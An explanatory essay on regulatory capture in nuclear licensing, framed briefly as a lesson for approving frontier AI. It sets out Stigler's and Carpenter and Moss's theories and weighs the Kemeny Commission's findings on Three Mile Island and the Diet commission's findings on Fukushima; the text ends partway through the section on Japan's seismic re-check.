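# Regulatory capture in nuclear licensing: Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the approval of frontier AI

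## How nuclear plants are approved, and what regulatory capture means

In countries with nuclear power, a company needs approval from a public body, the approving regulator, before it can build or run a reactor. The regulator must judge, mostly from documents the company wrote, whether the plant would contain its radioactive material if equipment failed or an earthquake struck. Critics have long suspected that regulators in this position come to serve the companies they judge. Economists and political scientists call this failing regulatory capture.

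After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that US licensing had sometimes favoured the industry's convenience over safety. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a commission of Japan's parliament, the Diet, concluded that the utilities had captured their regulators.

The question has come up again for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because some proposals would have a public body approve safety protocols that the developers write themselves. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules that legislators write to constrain them.

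### Licences and permits

In the 1970s, the United States licensed nuclear plants in two stages. A utility first applied for a construction permit, filing a preliminary safety analysis report that described the site, the main features of the design and the accidents the plant should withstand. The regulator's engineers reviewed the report and sent back questions, a standing committee of outside experts gave an opinion, and a licensing board held a public hearing. The utility did not have to submit complete design plans at this stage. Several years later, with the plant nearly finished, it filed a final safety analysis report and applied for an operating licence. The staff carried out the full safety review only at this point, when the utility had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars and refusing the licence would have been expensive.

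The Atomic Energy Commission gave Unit 2 at Three Mile Island its construction permit in 1969. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress had split off from the older agency under a 1974 act, gave it an operating licence in February 1978. The NRC could set aside a generic issue, meaning a safety problem common to several plants, and license a plant while its staff kept studying the problem. Unit 2 still had unresolved issues when the accident happened, thirteen months after it was licensed.

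Japan relied more than the United States on the first approval, an establishment permit that covered the site and the reactor's basic design. By 2011 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the industry ministry METI, reviewed applications for this permit, and an advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, reviewed them again. The utility then had to get its detailed construction plans approved and pass inspections before it could generate power, but it did not need a second licence, as an American utility did. Later checks consisted of regular inspections, a safety review that the utility carried out on its own plant every ten years, and a review of ageing for reactors near their thirtieth year. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, obtained the permit for Unit 1 in 1966. In February 2011 NISA approved TEPCO's maintenance plan for running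 that unit beyond forty years.

Under both systems, applicants and regulators argued mostly about the design basis, which is the set of accidents and natural events that the applicant must show the plant can withstand. A standard example is the sudden break of the largest pipe in the cooling system. The applicant has to show by calculation that the emergency pumps would get water to the fuel before it overheats. A severe accident is one that goes beyond the design basis and damages the reactor core. This happens, for example, when a plant loses all its electric power, the pumps stop and the fuel melts.

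Backfitting means applying new safety requirements to plants that a regulator has already approved, which it may want to do as knowledge of hazards improves. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the fire burned through cables that served several safety systems. The NRC later required older plants to separate or protect such cables. Backfitting tests a regulator's independence more than most of its work does, because the utility must pay to change a plant it already has permission to run. Before 2012, Japanese law gave the regulator no clear power to require it.

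### The two accidents

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to let off pressure but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so cooling water drained away unnoticed for more than two hours. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the system, assumed the whole system was full, and cut back the emergency water supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

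The Fukushima Daiichi accident began with an earthquake and a tsunami. The plant's original permit assumed a tsunami of about 3 metres, and TEPCO had later raised its own estimate to a little under 6. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site to about 14 or 15 metres above sea level and disabled most of the generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power. The three reactors that had been running lost their cooling, and their fuel melted over the next few days. Hydrogen explosions wrecked reactor buildings, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

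### Stigler's theory

The theory of capture developed around other industries. *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, argued that as a rule regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state has a power to coerce that private firms lack, so any industry with enough political strength will try to use that power. Stigler listed four things an industry may seek: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Industries usually prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

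Stigler also tried to test the idea. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He reasoned that if the limits reflected private interests, they should be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the average rail haul was long, since trucks competed poorly over long distances. The data showed both patterns. They also showed that states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, which fits a public motive just as well. The railways' influence was easier to see in Texas and Louisiana. A truck serving a single railway station there could carry 14,000 pounds, while a truck serving two or more stations, and so competing with the railway between them, could carry only 7,000.

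Stigler argued that voters put up with this because they rarely get to decide. Polling everyone on each truck limit or import quota would cost far too much, so voters give broad discretion to representatives, and a small group with a large stake can lobby those representatives.

Regulatory capture is associated with George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the article itself. His idea needs some adjusting to fit nuclear power, because the industries he described wanted more regulation to use against competitors, while the nuclear regulators were accused of asking too little of the plants.

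### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give a definition that covers both. They define capture as the result or process by which regulation, as written or as applied, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the interests of the regulated industry, by the intent and action of the industry itself. They call capture corrosive when firms get rules or enforcement made weaker than the legislature intended, or than the public interest would recommend. They say most recent complaints about captured agencies are of this kind, and the complaints about nuclear regulators are too.

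They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the damage is so great that the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing both the policy and the agency. A nuclear regulator that waived some expensive upgrades but still kept dangerous designs from being built would be weakly captured. A regulator that cared only about the industry would also be weakly captured if its work left the public better off on balance, because the distinction depends on results rather than motives. In the conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is much rarer than weak capture. Where strong capture is corrosive, the sensible remedy is a new regulator with a firmer mandate, since removing the rules would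 give the industry what it wanted.

To claim that capture has occurred, Carpenter and Moss say, one should:

- give an account of the public interest that is open to challenge and could turn out to be false;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, and meant to act, in pursuit of the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

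This standard is demanding, and much of the famous evidence doesn't meet it. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a commission would increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it contains only the prediction of a man with a stake in the matter, and no direct evidence of what the commission went on to do. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the nearest American case to a full demonstration of capture, there is no firm proof that the airlines' own actions produced the policy. They concede that so high a standard will miss some real capture, but accept this because they think false diagnoses are the more common error.

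An invented case shows why an outcome that favors industry is not enough to establish capture. Suppose a regulator requires utilities to test each emergency diesel generator every month. The utilities ask to test every three months, the regulator agrees, and the utilities save money. The regulator might have agreed because frequent cold starts wear out the engines, so that fewer tests leave the generators more likely to work in an emergency. An engineer at the agency might have misread the failure statistics. Or the utilities' association might have withheld its records of failed starts and had a friendly legislator threaten the agency's budget until the staff gave way. Only in the third case has the industry bent the rule against the public, and a single episode would still not meet the requirement that this happen "consistently or repeatedly". Because the utilities save the same amount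 in all three cases, an investigator would need the failure records, the reasons for the old rule and the correspondence between the association and the agency to determine which one occurred.

A disaster does not prove regulatory capture either. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) notes that policies have uncertain outcomes, so a bad result can follow from a decision that was reasonable given what people knew at the time, though he doubts that this explains the banking collapse that began in 2007. Similarly, whether the regulator should have required a higher sea wall at Fukushima depends on what it knew, or could have found out, before the tsunami.

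### Capture without bribes

In older theories, regulators give way to the industry because they gain by it, for example through a later job there or a budget that depends on the firms they oversee. Kwak thinks this leaves out a good deal, because regulators also act on beliefs about what is right, and the people around them influence those beliefs. He quotes the economist Willem Buiter, who described central bankers as "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the banks. Kwak calls this cultural capture, and Buiter calls it cognitive capture. The second term is more useful for nuclear licensing, where it means capture through shared assumptions and dependence on the industry's information, without bribes or threats.

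Regulatory capture is hard to prove. Kwak begins with a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the federal bank regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which exempted Citibank from California's law, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. The regulator may have meant to help the bank, but an official who sincerely believed that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules makes credit cheaper would have needed no inducement to make the same decision. Carpenter and Moss apply their usual test even to cases like this, so a shift in how officials think counts as capture only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately worked to bring it about.

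Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes a form of capture that does not require intent, which she calls information capture. It can arise when the law requires an agency to consider everything submitted to it but sets no limit on the amount. Companies with large technical staffs send in boxes of comments, memoranda and petitions, backed by the threat of a lawsuit. Groups that represent the general public lack the resources to read it all, and they drop out. The agency then hears from only one well-informed party, and over many small choices its rule comes to favor that party. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and the companies are not trying to manipulate anyone.

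Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, that unintended variety would not be capture. The disagreement matters in practice, because a ban on gifts and job offers would do little for an agency that has too few engineers to read what it receives. Wagner was writing about how agencies make general rules, chiefly on pollution and toxic substances, where outsiders can at least bring their own measurements. An agency licensing a reactor is even more dependent on industry, because the fullest account of how the plant will behave comes from the company that wants to run it.

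## The Kemeny Commission's case that US licensing served the industry's convenience

Two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed twelve people to investigate it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, included the governor of Arizona, the president of the steelworkers' union, a professor of nuclear engineering and a resident of nearby Middletown. They had six months, and Carter had specifically asked them to evaluate how the NRC licensed and inspected the plant. They and their staff took more than 150 formal depositions.

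The Kemeny Commission accepted that the operators had turned a minor fault into a serious accident by cutting back the emergency cooling water, but it didn't think this explained much. The operators had shallow training and confusing procedures, more than 100 alarms went off in the control room in the first few minutes, and nobody had passed on to them the lessons of an earlier near miss. The commission thought these conditions made an accident of this kind "eventually inevitable", and it blamed the utility, its suppliers and the NRC. It concluded that the NRC had "sometimes erred on the side of the industry's convenience" when its main job was to assure safety.

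### The promotional outlook

The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress created the NRC in 1974 partly to separate the two jobs. Five years later, the Kemeny Commission still saw the old promotional outlook in "key officers below the top". It quoted one of the NRC's five commissioners, who thought the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The Kemeny Commission itself found that the NRC was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that overall safety did not come first.

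One official's remark and a general impression of attitudes are weak evidence. Thomas Pigford, a professor of nuclear engineering, endorsed the report in general but disputed most of its licensing findings in a separate statement. He objected that nobody had directly examined attitudes, or could have, and that officials do not promote anything by weighing a safety measure's cost against its benefit.

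The findings on emergency planning are a stronger reply to him than the quotation. The NRC licensed plants without requiring the state to have an evacuation plan. It required the utility to plan only for a "low population zone", whose size the utility calculated from the distance at which a person would receive 25,000 millirems in a very serious accident. At Unit 2 that distance was two miles. The real accident released far less radiation than the calculation assumed, but NRC officials still considered evacuating people as far as 20 miles away. The Kemeny Commission found evidence that the NRC and its predecessor had neglected emergency planning partly because they trusted the reactors' safeguards, and partly because they did not want to raise public concern about nuclear power. Trust in the safeguards could be an honest engineering judgement, but avoiding public concern is a promoter's aim.

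### What applicants did not have to analyse

An applicant for a licence had to show that the plant could cope with a "single failure". According to the Kemeny Commission, the applicant did not have to work out what would happen if two systems failed independently, as happened at Unit 2. Pigford thought this misdescribed the rule, because the applicant had to assume at least three failures: a component failure that started an accident, the loss of either all external or all internal power, and then the failure of whichever single active component mattered most.

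Pigford's correction seems to describe the rule fairly, but it doesn't show that the review of Unit 2 was adequate. All three of those failures are equipment failures, whereas the core melted because operators turned down an emergency system that was working. Pigford himself agreed that the safety analyses had paid too little attention to what operators could do.

The reviewers had also concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, which happens so fast that only automatic equipment can respond. Small leaks develop slowly enough for operators to make things better or worse. A 1974 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, known as the Rasmussen report, had found small breaks much more likely than large ones and capable of the same consequences. Using the study's figures, the Kemeny Commission calculated that an accident like the one at Unit 2 "should have been expected" in the more than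 400 reactor-years that American reactors had run by 1979. The NRC had not used the study systematically in its design reviews.

This gap carried over into training. Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, trained operators on a simulator, a mock control room that imitated events in a plant. Before the accident, the simulator could not show the conditions that the operators at Unit 2 faced, in which the water level in the pressuriser (the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure) rose while the pressure in the reactor fell.

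The NRC's reviewers also sorted a plant's equipment by whether it was "safety-related". Equipment without this label did not have to undergo licensing review, meet the NRC's design criteria, have a backup or be testable, and NRC inspectors did not ordinarily inspect it. The agency had no precise criteria for the label. The utility classified each item first, and the NRC then approved the classification or asked for changes.

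At Unit 2, the relief valve that stuck open was not classed as "safety-related" because a block valve behind it could stop the flow. The block valve was not classed as safety-related either, because it had the relief valve in front of it. Each exemption relied on the other valve, so neither had to meet the standards that would have justified relying on it.

The NRC required quality assurance checks only on safety-related equipment, so Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, could satisfy it with a programme that left out the relief valve. The programme also left out the condensate polishers, the water purifiers that probably set off the accident. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors.

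Pigford defended the label by pointing out that omitting it also constrained the utility, which could not count on unlabelled active equipment when calculating how the plant would survive an accident. He thought the mistake was failing to see that such equipment could keep creating emergencies for the safety systems to handle. This is a better diagnosis than the Commission's complaint about "artificial categories", but both describe the same omission by the same reviewers.

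### How Unit 2 got its licence

In 1976, during the review for Unit 2's operating licence, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended further evaluation of various possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before the plant began commercial operation. The committee was a standing group of outside experts that looked at every application, and it was the only body independent of the NRC's staff that regularly reviewed safety questions. It had made the same recommendation for at least one other plant. The NRC's staff classified the request as a generic issue, and Unit 2 received its licence two years later with the question still open.

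The Kemeny Commission did not object to classifying some safety problems as "generic". It makes sense to study a shared problem once instead of separately at every plant, provided there is a deadline. But the NRC had no strict procedure for finishing these studies on time, and it had left some generic problems open for many years. One was the possibility that the control rods would fail to drop when a routine disturbance required a shutdown. The Commission suspected that the label had become "a convenient way of postponing decision on a difficult question".

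The advisory committee was in a poor position to insist because its members worked part-time, usually met once a month and had a very small staff. They therefore relied on the NRC's staff to follow up their concerns, and the NRC's staff had already put this one aside.

By then the owners had spent most of what the plant would cost. The Kemeny Commission wrote cautiously that the late safety review "may be influenced by economic considerations", which could make officials reluctant to order major changes. That pressure is plausible, but the Commission gave no example of a change that the NRC had declined to order at Unit 2 because the money was already spent. Pigford replied that applicants described the main safety features well enough at the construction stage, that the NRC and the applicant kept talking in the years between, and that a later decision let the NRC take account of newer technology.

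The licence left other safety items open, as NRC licences commonly did. One division of the NRC managed applications and another supervised working plants. If a newly licensed plant had many open items, the second division could refuse to take it over, and then neither gave it enough attention. Unit 2 had been in this position for 13 months when the accident happened. Licensing a plant with open items was a real concession to the utility, which could start selling electricity before it had settled every question, but the gap between the two divisions helped nobody.

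Unit 2 was also spared some newer standards because of its age. In 1975 the NRC issued a Standard Review Plan with updated requirements, but exempted plants that had received their construction permits before September of that year. Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, said that if the agency had reviewed the new requirements one by one, it would probably have made plants like Unit 2 install more than one kind of trigger for sealing the containment building. Unit 2 sealed its containment only when the pressure inside rose above 4 pounds per square inch, which took several hours. This omission had little effect on how much radiation escaped.

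In another case of the NRC leaving operating plants alone, its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told a congressional committee that the agency had not imposed stricter emergency plans on them because it had to balance costs against safety. The committee looked into the cost and found no significant burden. Citing unchecked costs in this way comes close to what the Commission meant by the industry's convenience. Pigford pointed to a programme for re-evaluating older plants that the NRC had begun more than three years earlier and that had led to physical changes at some of them, but even he conceded that progress on emergency plans had been "somewhat slow".

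### The warning from Davis-Besse

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The water level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators, apparently trusting the level, interfered with the emergency cooling. The operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake eighteen months later. Davis-Besse was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and its operators closed the block valve after about twenty minutes, so nothing serious followed.

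Several people saw what could have happened:

- An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memorandum that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered the core. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. This was 13 months before the accident.
- An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this kind of error.
- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, analysed the confusing combination of rising level and falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the advisory committee all received his analysis, and the company took nine months to respond to it.

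None of them got a warning to the operators. When the NRC published an account of Davis-Besse, it filed the event under "valve malfunction" and did not mention that the operators had interrupted the emergency cooling.

An NRC inspector raised the same point inside the agency in 1978 and tried for about five months to get action, without success. He then used a policy that allowed staff to go directly to the NRC's commissioners. Two of them met him one week before the accident and thought his complaint serious enough to explore further.

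The Kemeny Commission called the general problem a lack of "closure": people raised safety questions and studied them to some extent, but nobody carried them through to a decision or told those who needed to know. Davis-Besse is strong evidence of this problem but weak evidence that the NRC was serving the industry, because sending out a page of instructions would have cost very little. Babcock & Wilcox also mislaid the warning, even though it had a strong commercial reason to prevent the ruin of a reactor it had built.

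### Inspection by reading the utility's records

Once a plant had its licence, the NRC's Office of Inspection and Enforcement was supposed to check that the utility followed the rules. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 1978 that inspectors of construction work did little testing of their own and relied heavily on the utility's self-evaluation. They also spent little time watching the work and did not routinely talk to the people doing it. The Kemeny Commission found similar habits at operating plants. Shortly before the accident, the principal inspector for Unit 2 completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without physically examining any equipment.

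There were many problems for him to find. Temperatures in the pipe beyond the relief valve had been too high for weeks, and the utility's own procedures required the operators to close the block valve when that happened. Investigators later found boron stalactites more than a foot long hanging from the valves in the other unit's containment building. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

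The inspectors also depended on reports that utilities wrote about their own mishaps. Utilities and suppliers had a strong financial reason not to look too closely for safety problems, because reporting one could lead to stricter and more expensive rules. The office made little effort to review these reports systematically and relied on individual employees to remember earlier events. Early in 1979 GAO also criticised the office for sometimes combining continuing violations into one, taking too long to impose fines, or reducing them to spare a company financial hardship.

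Pigford thought it unrealistic to expect inspectors to repeat much of the utilities' testing, because doing so would take enormous resources. He thought the only practical approach was to audit the industry's own tests carefully. He may well be right about the testing, but an auditor can still walk through the plant and check the valves.

The same dependence affected the licensing of operators. The NRC set and marked the examination, but a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still qualify on the average score. Unit 2's operators had scored above the national average, which the utility took as proof that its training was good enough. The NRC had failed to notice basic faults in the emergency procedures the operators were learning. The Kemeny Commission thought the NRC's role might have made training worse by encouraging utilities to treat a mediocre standard as satisfactory.

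### How much of this the industry caused

The Kemeny Commission never describes the NRC as captured, either in its overview, findings and recommendations or in its members' separate statements. This omission is weak evidence against capture, since Stigler's article on regulation doesn't use the phrase "regulatory capture" either. It matters more whether the findings would meet Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires evidence that the industry itself acted to shift policy and succeeded.

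As early as 1975, the NRC considered requiring additional instruments to help operators diagnose an accident. The Kemeny Commission found that opposition from the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, delayed the requirement. The Forum argued, among other things, that the instruments would cover "Class 9" accidents, the NRC's term for accidents beyond the design basis. During the Three Mile Island accident, the control room did not display the full range of core temperatures, which added to the confusion when the operators tried to reduce the pressure quickly.

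Pigford disputed this finding as well. He dated the Forum's reply to 1978 and called the Commission's summary of it unbalanced. He also thought the NRC's proposal lacked a technical basis, and he expected an industry to resist unwarranted changes proposed in the name of safety. He said the instruments already installed at Unit 2 could measure enough to diagnose the accident, but the control room showed only part of their range. If he was right, the delayed rule might not have helped. Even on the Commission's account, a trade association argued openly against one proposal and got a delay, which is too little to establish capture.

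Other findings show that the NRC was lenient to utilities, but not that any utility brought this about. These include the reduced fines, the generic label and the reluctance to upgrade older plants. The NRC had also waived a required test of the filters meant to trap radioactive iodine in Unit 2's fuel handling building, and the filters did not perform as designed during the accident. The agency's staff also typically negotiated informally with applicants before the formal hearings on construction permits. Such meetings would have given companies a chance to press their case, but the Commission did not report what anyone said in them.

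A large share of the findings concern bad management. The NRC's offices worked separately and shared little information. No identifiable office examined how a plant's major systems affected one another, and none specialised in how people and machines work together. The five commissioners were unsure of their role and worked in Washington while most of their staff were in Maryland. They had also largely cut themselves off from licensing decisions, partly through strict rules against discussing pending cases with some of their staff. Agencies adopt such rules to stay impartial, but here they had made the agency harder to run. Pigford, who was not hostile to the industry, complained that too few of the NRC's staff had practical experience of designing or operating reactors. An agency captured through the exchange of jobs with the industry would more likely have too many such staff.

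Cognitive capture fits more of the evidence. Witnesses kept using the word "mindset", and Mattson used it five times in ten minutes at one hearing. After years of operation without visible harm to any member of the public, the NRC and the utilities had both become convinced that plants were safe enough. But it isn't obvious that the industry created this conviction. The government had set up the Atomic Energy Commission to promote nuclear power, and many of its officials would have believed in the technology before there was much of an industry to persuade them. The Kemeny Commission traced the outlook to that agency. Nothing in its findings shows that firms deliberately worked to create it, which Carpenter and Moss would require for capture.

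The industry did not gain much from easy licensing either, so "convenience" is probably the right word for what it received. Easy licensing saved the plant's owners money and trouble for a few years, then helped to ruin their reactor. The Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion even if the owners could repair the plant.

The NRC also ran its own inquiry. Rogovin (1980), in *NRC Special Inquiry on TMI (Rogovin Report)*, examined the technical causes of the accident and how the agency's regulatory processes had worked. The Kemeny Commission reported to the President, whereas Rogovin's inquiry was meant to help the NRC carry out its responsibilities. The inquiry's organisers recognised that an agency investigating itself might have a conflict of interest.

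GAO, Congress's auditor, compared eight investigations of the accident in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and found them uneven in depth but generally consistent. Most investigators blamed a combination of equipment faults, poor design, and inadequate training and procedures, which bad management could explain as easily as capture. GAO added that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important, given its strategy for licensing and reactor design. Earlier GAO reports had identified many of the same problems. The NRC therefore had the information but did not act on it because of its assumptions about which accidents mattered. This supports the Kemeny Commission's emphasis on attitudes but does not show where those attitudes came from.

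### The remedies, and Nader's complaint

The Kemeny Commission proposed to abolish the five-member body at the head of the NRC and put a single administrator in charge, chosen from outside the agency. A separate committee of up to 15 people, including members of the general public, would watch over the performance of both the agency and the industry. Several proposals answered the licensing failures directly:

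- The agency would set deadlines for resolving generic issues, and for any specific safety issue it left open when it licensed a plant.
- Where plans were complete enough, it could hold one combined hearing for construction and operation, before the utility had spent most of the money.
- It would systematically review operating plants to see whether new requirements should apply to them.
- It would presume in favour of a safety improvement unless the costs clearly outweighed it.
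- The advisory committee could take part in licensing hearings as a party and demand a formal response from the agency.
- A new office of lawyers, who took no part in the informal negotiations with applicants, would make sure that hearings addressed the vital safety questions.

The last two would have made it harder for staff and applicants to settle matters between themselves. Most of the others would suit any badly run agency, whether or not the industry had influenced it. President Carter's reorganisation plan gave the NRC's chairman more power but kept the five commissioners.

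Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona, thought his fellow commissioners had left out the most serious question, which was who should be allowed to run a nuclear plant. In a separate statement, he wrote that the NRC had assumed any utility that wanted a reactor could have one. About 40 utilities were operating reactors by then, and he saw many indications that Metropolitan Edison was not the only one that fell short.

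The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought the report too mild. In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, he argued that its findings repeated what informed critics had said for a decade, and that only a halt to new plants would have given them force. The Commission had warned that nothing would change if the same organisations carried out the reforms with the same attitudes. Nader asked why it then let those organisations keep issuing licences. He noted that the industry was relieved and blamed Kemeny for not leading the members to an agreement.

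The voting record partly supports Nader. Six members voted to stop new construction permits until the President and Congress had considered the various inquiries into the accident, one short of the seven votes needed. Four voted against and two abstained. Eight of the twelve supported at least one of three proposals for a halt, but they could not agree on the conditions. Kemeny voted for the six-vote proposal and for a stronger version of it, so Nader was wrong to claim that he avoided the matter entirely, although a chairman can vote for a motion without working hard to pass it. The members did agree unanimously that before issuing each new permit or licence the NRC should consider the safety improvements they had recommended, check that the utility was competent, and require approved emergency plans. Russell Peterson, a member of the Commission and head of the National Audubon Society,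 came close to Nader's view when he wrote that the Commission and its staff had not been free of the mindset they criticised in the NRC.

Nader also complained that the Commission had neglected the public's access to the agency's decisions. This is too strong, because the report did recommend giving interested people a meaningful chance to take part when the agency made general rules, along with the technical material they would need to challenge those rules. But he was right that it did not propose public funding for citizens' groups that intervened in licensing cases, or protection for whistleblowers. Funding would have mattered most if the real problem was that the NRC heard mainly from companies. The experience of the inspector who spent five months trying to raise the Davis-Besse incident shows that whistleblower protection would have been useful on either diagnosis.

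## The Diet commission's case that utilities captured Japan's regulators

The Kemeny Commission never called the NRC captured, but its Japanese counterpart used the term in the foreword to its report. In 2011 both houses of the Diet voted unanimously to create the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), the first inquiry of its kind in Japan's constitutional history. NAIIC answered to parliament, while the cabinet, a private group and TEPCO ran the other main inquiries, as *Lessons From Fukushima* recounts. Kiyoshi Kurokawa chaired it. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, its ten members were two medical doctors, a seismologist, a chemist, two lawyers, a diplomat, a local resident, a businessperson and a journalist.

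The commission's members took up their posts in December 2011 and reported about six months later. The authoritative text is their Japanese report, NAIIC's *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*. Most foreign readers know the English summary, NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, which carries a notice that the Japanese version prevails wherever the two differ. The two versions differ on two points that matter for the charge of capture.

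The commission had more legal power than most accident inquiries. It could demand documents, and if anyone refused to cooperate, it could ask the Diet to use its own investigative powers. The commission demanded 13 items, and explains in its English summary that it had to use this power against NISA, which had failed to answer several requests for evidence. It never asked the Diet to step in, because every witness it needed agreed to appear.

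The commission conducted more than 900 hours of interviews. The often-quoted figure of 1,167 people interviewed counts each person once per interview. The commission also sent over 2,000 requests for material to TEPCO, the regulators and others, and questioned 38 witnesses at 19 public meetings. It surveyed more than 10,000 evacuated residents and about 2,400 people who had been working at the plant, but their answers mostly concern the evacuation and the emergency. In examining the relationship between utilities and regulators, the commission concentrated on the Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC), the utilities' lobbying association.

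### The charge

NAIIC argued that TEPCO faced no market competition, knew far more about its reactors than any official did, and used that advantage to press successive regulators, mainly through FEPC, to postpone or soften rules. The regulators gave way so often, the commission said, that they ended up in a "reversed relationship" in which they were the utilities' *toriko*, or captives, and supervision of nuclear safety collapsed. It considered this the root cause of the accident, which it therefore called a man-made disaster.

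In a footnote, the commission defines regulatory capture as a state in which the regulator devotes itself to maximising the profits of the industry it regulates. Its own evidence doesn't show capture that complete. Elsewhere it describes officials and utilities trying to find a compromise that both could present as respectable, on the understanding that no existing reactor would have to stop. The officials would have had nothing to bargain over if they had cared only about the utilities' profits.

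The two versions of the report also differ on what caused the capture. In the English summary, NAIIC claims that the regulators' lack of expertise "resulted in" regulatory capture. In the Japanese text, the regulators became captives "for reasons such as" lack of expertise. The commission also says that the regulators feared lawsuits against plants they had already approved, and that NISA belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. The English wording makes capture sound like a by-product of incompetence, which would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition because it requires the industry to have acted. The Japanese wording allows for industry action, which NAIIC does allege.

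Kurokawa told one of the commission's meetings that a regulator may not excuse itself by saying that it cannot match the operators' expertise or that the operators bear the primary responsibility for accidents. The Cabinet Secretariat later reproduced his comment.

In the foreword, NAIIC went further back, to the decades of rapid growth, when politicians, officials and business leaders pursued nuclear power together as national policy. It blamed nearly fifty years of one-party rule, lifetime employment, promotion by seniority, and a "mindset" that took all this for granted. Witnesses to the Kemeny Commission had also kept using the word "mindset". This history fits poorly with the charge of capture, because if the state already wanted reactors, the utilities did not have to influence it much. The case therefore depends less on the foreword than on particular decisions, mainly four of them.

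### The long blackout

A reactor needs alternating current to run its large pumps and direct current, usually from batteries, to run its instruments and some of its valves. In a station blackout the grid and the diesel generators both fail, so the operators have to cool the fuel with whatever equipment runs on steam and batteries until someone restores the power.

In 1993 the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the guidelines for safety reviews, said applicants did not have to plan for a long blackout because a total loss of power was improbable and Japanese plants could withstand one well enough. NAIIC found that the Nuclear Safety Commission had got the operators to write these reasons. This is the second point on which the two versions differ, as the English summary attributes the request to NISA, which did not exist in 1993.

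The request came from the regulator, so no utility had to lobby for the exemption at that moment. The officials had a conclusion that suited the utilities, and they asked the utilities to justify it. A regulator can properly ask a company for data on how long its batteries last, or even for a draft analysis, as long as the regulator's own engineers then look for faults in it. But if the regulator has already decided in the company's favour and asks the company for the reasons, the review serves no purpose.

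Japanese officials later considered adding blackout measures to the guidelines, as regulators abroad had done, and looked into the reliability of direct-current supplies. They revised nothing, and the statement that a long blackout needed no consideration was still in force in March 2011.

It is less clear how much a stricter rule would have helped. The tsunami knocked out the batteries as well as the alternating current at Units 1 and 2, and standard analyses of a station blackout assume that the batteries survive. Unit 3 supports the commission's case better, because it kept battery power until the early hours of 13 March, a day and a half after the flood. A utility that had prepared for a blackout of several days would have had spare batteries or a mobile generator to bring in, although debris and damaged roads would have slowed the work.

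### The seismic re-check

When TEPCO applied for the permits for Units 1 to 3 in the late 1960s, seismologists thought the area fairly quiet. The designers assumed a peak ground acceleration of 265 gal, a little over a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission issued a much revised seismic guideline, and NISA told every nuclear utility to assess its existing plants against it. TEPCO proposed a new design figure of 600 gal for Fukushima Daiichi.

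The utilities had resisted any rule that would force them to rebuild old plants to the new standard. NISA asked each utility to review its own plants, a process called a "back-check", instead of imposing a binding backfit. NAIIC records that operators helped prepare the new guideline before the public deliberations on it began.

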